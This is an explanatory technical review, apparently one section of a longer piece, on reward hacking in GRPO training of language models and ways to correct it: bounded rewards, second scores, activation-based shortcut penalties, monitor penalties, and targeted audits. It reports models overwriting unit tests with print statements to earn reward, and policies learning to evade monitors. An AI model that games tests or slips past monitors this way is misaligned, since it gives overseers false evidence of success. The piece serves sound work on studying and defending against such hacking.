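| 6 | −0.45 | +0.0001 | +0.05 |
| 7 | +0.45 | +0.0017 | +0.68 |
| 8 | +1.34 | +0.0023 | +0.91 |

With centring alone, the policy learns almost nothing from this group, which is the purpose of the bound. Adding the division gives the highest score an advantage of 0.91, even if an exploit produced it. The curve still makes the top answer's lead over the next one smaller than it would be with the raw reward.

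The reference also stops mattering in such groups. Well above it, $\sigma(z) \approx 1 - e^{-z}$ and $\log\sigma(z) \approx -e^{-z}$. With $z = r - r_{\text{ref}}$, both curves therefore give rewards that differ within the group only through

$$-e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})} = -e^{r_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{-r}.$$

The division cancels the factor $e^{r_{\text{ref}}}$ because it is the same for every answer to the prompt. Raising all four scores by another three points would leave the last column almost unchanged, and the log-sigmoid would give nearly the same advantages. Only the small constant $\varepsilon$ or rounding eventually stops the stretching.

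The bound still helps in groups that mix ordinary and extreme scores. Suppose two of four answers score the same as the reference, one scores 5 points above it and one scores 20 above. With raw rewards, GRPO gives the extreme answer an advantage of +1.68 and the one at 5 points −0.15. With the sigmoid they get +1.01 and +0.99, so the extreme score earns almost no extra credit.

Developers can keep the bound by skipping the division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, or by dividing by a fixed number instead. If the reward is a percentile estimated from a finite set of reference answers, then once every answer in a group beats all the reference answers, they all get the same reward and the group has no effect on training.

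Fu and colleagues also tested PAR with GRPO. Shifting or rescaling all rewards doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so the linear methods in their comparison have no effect with GRPO. On Gemma2-2B with groups of five, PAR did slightly better than the raw reward late in training. But neither run showed hacking, so there was little for a bound to prevent. Fu and colleagues suggest that GRPO is more stable because it has no value network for large rewards to disrupt. This doesn't protect against hacking in general, since hacking occurred in GRPO runs described in earlier sections.

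The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the division weakens the bound in practice. One could test this by training on the same bounded reward with and without the division, using a reward model that GRPO does exploit.

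## What does an exploit do to the other answers in its group, and can this be corrected?

An exploit with a high reward raises the group's mean, so the honest answers beside it get lower advantages, and training may even discourage the best of them. Correcting the mean alone doesn't help, because the exploit keeps its undeserved reward. The more successful corrections change the exploit's reward or weight before normalisation, which requires information beyond the group's rewards, such as a second score, the model's internal activations or a stricter check.

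### How the mean shifts

Suppose three honest answers are accurately scored at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The table shows what happens when an exploit scoring 1.0 joins the group, and when a second exploit replaces the weakest honest answer.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Advantage of the 0.7 answer | Advantage of each exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | – |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.625 | +0.075 | +0.375 |
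| 0.7, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

With two exploits in the group, training makes the best honest answer less likely.

If an exploit gives one answer $\delta$ undeserved points, that answer's centred reward rises by $\delta(1 - 1/G)$ and every other answer's falls by $\delta/G$. If the exploiting answer in the second row deserves only 0.1, $\delta = 0.9$ and each honest answer loses 0.225. The exploit also increases the spread, so dividing by the spread shrinks the gaps between honest answers. The 0.7 answer leads the 0.5 answer by 1.22 in the first row but by only 0.77 in the second.

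### Why the gradient is still unbiased

The group mean estimates the policy's expected reward, which the exploit raises. If honest answers average 0.5, the exploit scores 1, and a share $p$ of all answers use it, the expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5p$. This exceeds 0.7 once $p$ is above 40%, and then even an exact baseline gives the 0.7 answer a negative advantage. The policy can use the exploit more often only by giving honest answers less often. The expected gradient is correct for the given reward, and the error is in the reward itself.

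Comparing all four answers in the second row with the honest mean of 0.5 would restore the honest answers' advantages to +0.2, 0 and −0.2. But the exploit would get +0.5, so its lead would not change and training would favour it just as strongly.

Shrinking the exploit's advantage after centring is only a partial remedy. Setting it to zero leaves the honest answers with +0.075, −0.125 and −0.325. These sum to −0.375, so training lowers their combined probability, and the exploit gains what they lose. To see how much, let a single logit control the exploit and let $\Delta$ be its average lead over honest answers. In a large group, the push on the logit is

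$$p(1-p)\Delta \;\text{ normally, and }\; p^2(1-p)\Delta \;\text{ with every exploit's advantage set to zero.}$$

If half the answers use the exploit, half the push remains. Excluding the exploits before computing the mean removes the push entirely, because the honest answers' advantages then sum to zero.

### Comparing two scores for each answer

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, use a second score to decide how far to trust the first. Their method has three steps:

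1. Subtract the second score from the training score. If the training score is much higher, the answer gets a reliability $w$ below one.
2. Estimate the centre of each group's rewards, giving unreliable answers less weight.
3. Measure each reward's distance from that centre on a scale shared by the whole batch, limit the result to between −1 and 1, and multiply it by the answer's reliability and a factor for the group's.

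In their medical experiment, an answer keeps full reliability if its training score is no more than 0.16 above its second score. A gap of 0.2 reduces the reliability $w$ to 0.49, and a gap of 0.3 reduces it to 0.07. If the exploit in the four-answer group had a reliability of 0.07, the weighted mean would be 0.51 instead of 0.625, and the best honest answer would get almost its full 0.2.

Tian and colleagues compare several ways of using the reliability when one answer has an inflated reward and all the others score zero. For a group of eight and a reliability of 0.01, their formulas give:

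| Method | Inflated answer | Each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| GRPO, then multiplied by reliability | +0.03 | −0.38 |
| Weighted mean and weighted spread | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| STAR-GRPO | At most 0.01 | At most 0.001 in size |

Multiplying the inflated answer's advantage by a small weight after normalisation limits its effect on the policy, but the other seven answers are still penalised because its reward has already raised the group mean. Using the weights to compute the mean and spread brings back the near-tie problem. Reducing the outlier's weight also shrinks the spread, so if the other rewards are nearly equal, dividing by it magnifies small differences between them.

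The medical experiment trained Qwen3-4B with groups of sixteen answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against a rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the second score without seeing the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't used in training, gave the STAR-GRPO model 0.317 and the GRPO model 0.271, although GRPO had the higher training score (0.564 against 0.549). This is consistent with reduced hacking. But STAR-GRPO used a second judge and GRPO didn't, so the comparison doesn't show whether weighting works better than averaging the two judges' scores.

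Their other experiment is weaker evidence for the weighting. It fed the policy's token IDs straight into a reward model with a different vocabulary, so meaningless text could score highly. GRPO's score rose from −1.9 to 9.6 while its answers grew to the maximum length. STAR-GRPO avoided this, but it trained on the score of the correctly decoded text, which alone removes the loophole. Average reliability never fell below 0.98, so the weighting had little effect on most answers.

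Methods of this kind cannot detect an error that both scores share. Tian and colleagues prove that if an exploit raises both scores by the same amount, the difference between them does not change.

### Looking for shortcuts in the model's activations

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) takes its extra information from inside the model. Wu and Tang trained two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems, giving 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing all the tests. The models could also overwrite the test function. Their first attempts to do so failed because they wrote tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. They then returned to honest solutions for about 15 steps, but these rarely succeeded. After that, they learned to replace the tests with print statements, which cannot fail.

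The correction, Advantage Modification, starts from 60 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence describes taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other describes doing the task properly. The average difference between the model's activations on the two gives a "shortcut" direction. Projecting an answer's activations onto this direction gives the answer a shortcut score, and $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which that score exceeds the group's average. (The paper describes reading the activations at the end of the prompt, but those would be identical for the whole group, so the score presumably comes from the answers.) Answers with a positive $z_i$ then lose reward in one of two ways:

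$$r_i' = r_i - \alpha z_i \quad\text{(additive)}, \qquad r_i' = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big) \quad\text{(multiplicative)}.$$

GRPO then normalises the reduced rewards as usual. If the discount were applied to the advantage instead, honest answers would still be compared with the inflated mean. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a hack's advantage depend on its group, and a single hack among seven failures gets +2.65. A penalty applied after normalisation would have to exceed 2.65 to make that advantage negative, whereas lowering the hack's reward below that of the failures makes it negative in any such group. With centring alone, subtracting a fixed penalty before or after would give nearly the same expected update.

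The table shows how often the trained 4-billion-parameter model, Phi-4-mini, overwrote the tests when it could, and how many problems it solved when it couldn't.

| Training | Hacks | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating answers | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% |
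| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Environment with no loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% |

With Wu and Tang's setting of $\alpha = 2$, the multiplicative version, which they describe as a discount, reverses the sign of the reward for any positive $z$, because $\sigma(z)$ is then above one half. A hack with $z = 1$ falls from 3.5 points to −1.6. With $\alpha = 1$ it would keep 0.94 points, still more than the 0.5 for honest code that fails. This probably explains why the hack rate was 84.0% with $\alpha = 1$ and 24.9% with $\alpha = 2$. The additive penalty leaves the same hack with 1.5 points, which would explain its weaker effect.

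The shortcut score is itself relative to the group, so the additive penalty weakens as the exploit spreads. If all hacks have one score and all honest answers another, a hack has $z = 3$ when 10% of answers are hacks but only 0.33 when 90% are. In a group with no hacks, the multiplicative version also removes the reward from every correct answer with an above-average shortcut score. Even so, it left accuracy almost unchanged, at 15.0%, in the environment without the loophole.

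### Penalising or removing suspected hacks

Experiments from late 2025 used a similar LeetCode environment to compare two ways of handling answers that a monitor (a program or model) flagged as suspected hacks. One subtracted the 3 points for correctness from each flagged answer's reward, and the other removed flagged answers from the update. Qwen3-4B trained without either method hacked 79% of the time.

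With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and removal left it at 0.9%. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Removal was slightly less effective at preventing hacking because some correct answers also overwrote the tests. These answers weren't hacks, so they stayed in the update and continued to reinforce overwriting.

The gap widened with less accurate monitors. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with removal and in one with the penalty. The penalty's drawback was that it also applied to honest answers the monitor wrongly flagged. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with the penalty solved about 2 percentage points fewer problems than those trained with removal.

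The one penalty run that failed had a monitor with 90% accuracy. A flagged hack kept the 0.5 points for format, and a hack that slipped through earned 3.5, so the average was

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is more than the 0.5 points for an honest failure. Hacking therefore still paid on problems that the model couldn't solve. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1.

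A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would work. A simple classifier that used the model's activations was right only 80% of the time during training, but no run with a penalty based on it ended in hacking. A language-model judge was right about half the time, yet it flagged 85% to 95% of hacks. A penalty based on the judge still protected against hacking, but the model solved clearly fewer problems.

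Policies may also learn to avoid detection. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one of these runs, answers grew beyond 1,000 tokens, and the judge made more mistakes on answers of that length. In a follow-up paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong and Engels (2026) found that policies can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors. Monitors suppressed hacking when they gave the policy more to learn from, but policies also evaded these monitors more often. Including easier problems in training could also reduce hacking, which fits Wu and Tang's finding that the models returned to hacking when rewards for honest answers were scarce.

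### How low should a hack's reward go?

A stricter check may be available but too resource-intensive to run on every answer. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study which answers to recheck and what reward to give a caught hack. Let $a$ be the reward for passing the weaker test and $b$ the reward for failing it. They propose giving a caught hack $2b - a$ instead of the more obvious choice, $b$, which any other failure receives. The proposed reward is as far below $b$ as the hack's original reward was above it.

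Take a group of sixteen with four hacks and twelve failures, where $a = 3.5$ and $b = 0.5$:

| Reward for each hack | Centred reward, hacks | Centred reward, failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Giving hacks a reward of 0.5 removes the incentive in this group, but the policy learns nothing from it, and hacks in unchecked groups are still reinforced. A reward of −2.5 exactly reverses the push towards hacking. Li and colleagues prove that lowering the reward of all the hacks in a group together never increases their combined advantage, with or without division by the spread. With the division, any reward below $b$ reverses the push in this group almost completely, because the coefficients again cancel. In one run, a reward of −0.25 suppressed hacking, as −2.5 did.

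The choice of groups to recheck also matters. Rechecking a third of such groups at random reverses the push in that third but leaves it in the other two thirds, so hacks still gain on average. With a limited budget, it is better to start with the groups where hacks gain most. In a group of sixteen, a hack has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only answer to pass, but 0.56 if it is one of twelve hacks that are the only answers to pass. (Both values use a standard deviation that divides by $G - 1$.) The method therefore rechecks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes.

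They tested this on LeetCode with Qwen3-4B, starting from a checkpoint where 24% of answers were hacks. The last column covers the final ten of 40 training steps.

| Answers rechecked | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| All passes | 0.5 | 1.4% to 21.1% |
| All passes | −2.5 | 0% |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
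| A third of passes, random groups | −2.5 | 36.3% to 51.7% |
| A third of passes, fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0% to 0.2% |

The rows with "all" and "a third" of passes cover three runs each, and the other rows cover one each. Checking the groups with the fewest passes took about half as many checks as choosing groups at random, because the budget shrank as hacks disappeared. A budget of a tenth of passes was too small, and hacking ended above 40% in both runs.

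These results come from two coding environments, using small models and short runs that began after hacking had emerged. They also depend on the strict check being reliable. If it misses some exploits, training would push the policy towards them.

### Why dividing by the spread breaks part of the theory

Random checks can be unbiased if the correction to each caught hack is enlarged to make up for the hacks that are missed. If the algorithm checks each passing answer with probability $\pi$ and an uncaught hack gets reward $a$, it can give each caught hack $a + (c-a)/\pi$, so that hacks get the intended reward $c$ on average. With centring alone, advantages are linear in the rewards, so the expected gradient is the same as if the algorithm checked every answer and gave every hack $c$. The checks affect this expectation only through each hack's probability of being checked and the size of the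 correction.

This result no longer holds with division, because the correction also changes the divisor. Take a group of four hacks and four failures from the second environment, Countdown-Code, where $a = 1.2$, $b = 0.2$, $c = -0.8$ and $\pi = 0.28$. A caught hack gets a reward of −5.94. If the check catches only one, the spread becomes so large that its advantage is limited to −2.42, close to the lowest possible value. The three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each, more than the honest failures at +0.17. Averaged over all possible checks, the hacks' combined advantage divided by the group size is +0.016, compared with −0.468 when every hack is caught. With centring alone, it is −0.25 in both cases.

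The training results matched the algebra. In single runs, these random checks left a hack rate of 0.8% with centring alone and 19.1% with the division. Even without the division, models trained with random checks solved a smaller share of new problems, by 6 to 12 percentage points, than those trained by checking the groups with the fewest passes. Li and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to noise. Their own method works with or without the division. In Countdown-Code, removing the division raised the share of correct answers late in training by 4 to 11 percentage points, though the answers also became longer.

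### Baselines that depend on the answer

A baseline that depends on the answer can also weaken an exploit, because it changes what the policy learns. Proposals of this kind limit how much the policy can learn from any high reward, without trying to identify which rewards are wrong.

TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that the usual advantage lets the same kind of reward update a policy without limit, so an exploit with a one-point lead keeps gaining probability until it displaces all other answers. Their alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), subtracts a learned estimate $q(y)$ of the chosen answer's own reward instead of the average over answers. Once this estimate is accurate, the answer's advantage is zero.

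For a simple case, suppose each sampled answer changes only its own logit, by $\eta\,(r-q)$, and $q$ starts at zero and moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to $r$ each time. The total change in the logit is then

$$\eta\,\big[r + (1-\alpha)r + (1-\alpha)^2 r + \dots\big] = \frac{\eta\, r}{\alpha}.$$

The final policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta r/\alpha}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. This has the same form as the ideal policy under a KL penalty, with $\beta = \alpha/\eta$. If $\eta = \alpha$, an exploit that starts at 50% probability and leads by one point of reward stops at 73%, as in the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, and so would a better honest answer with the same lead.

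The evidence is limited. TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn trained a small transformer on a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. PPO settled on a single action, while ACTDE kept a mixture. They describe their results as mixed beyond simple table-based policies and say it's unclear whether the method converges. Later work also attributes much of this narrowing to the objective itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to maximising expected reward, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that when the KL penalty is weak, even the optimal policy often concentrates on few answers.

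Another proposal modifies PPO to discourage words that look like shortcuts. At each position, it estimates the advantage of the policy's most probable next token. If that advantage is far above that of a typical sampled token, the update makes the probable token less likely. The reasoning is that good writing rarely depends on one word, so a large gain from a single token suggests an exploit.

The test used GPT-2 small, one prompt about existential philosophers and a reward for positive sentiment that usually fell between −0.5 and 0.5. Any text containing "Nietzsche" received 1.0 instead. Across 50 runs per method, the word appeared in 85% of texts after ordinary training and in 26% with the modification. Sentiment scores measured without the bonus were about the same for both. The modified policies still began to exploit the bonus towards the end of training, so the method may only delay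 hacking. It could also penalise legitimate gains, since changing a single digit can make a mathematical answer correct.
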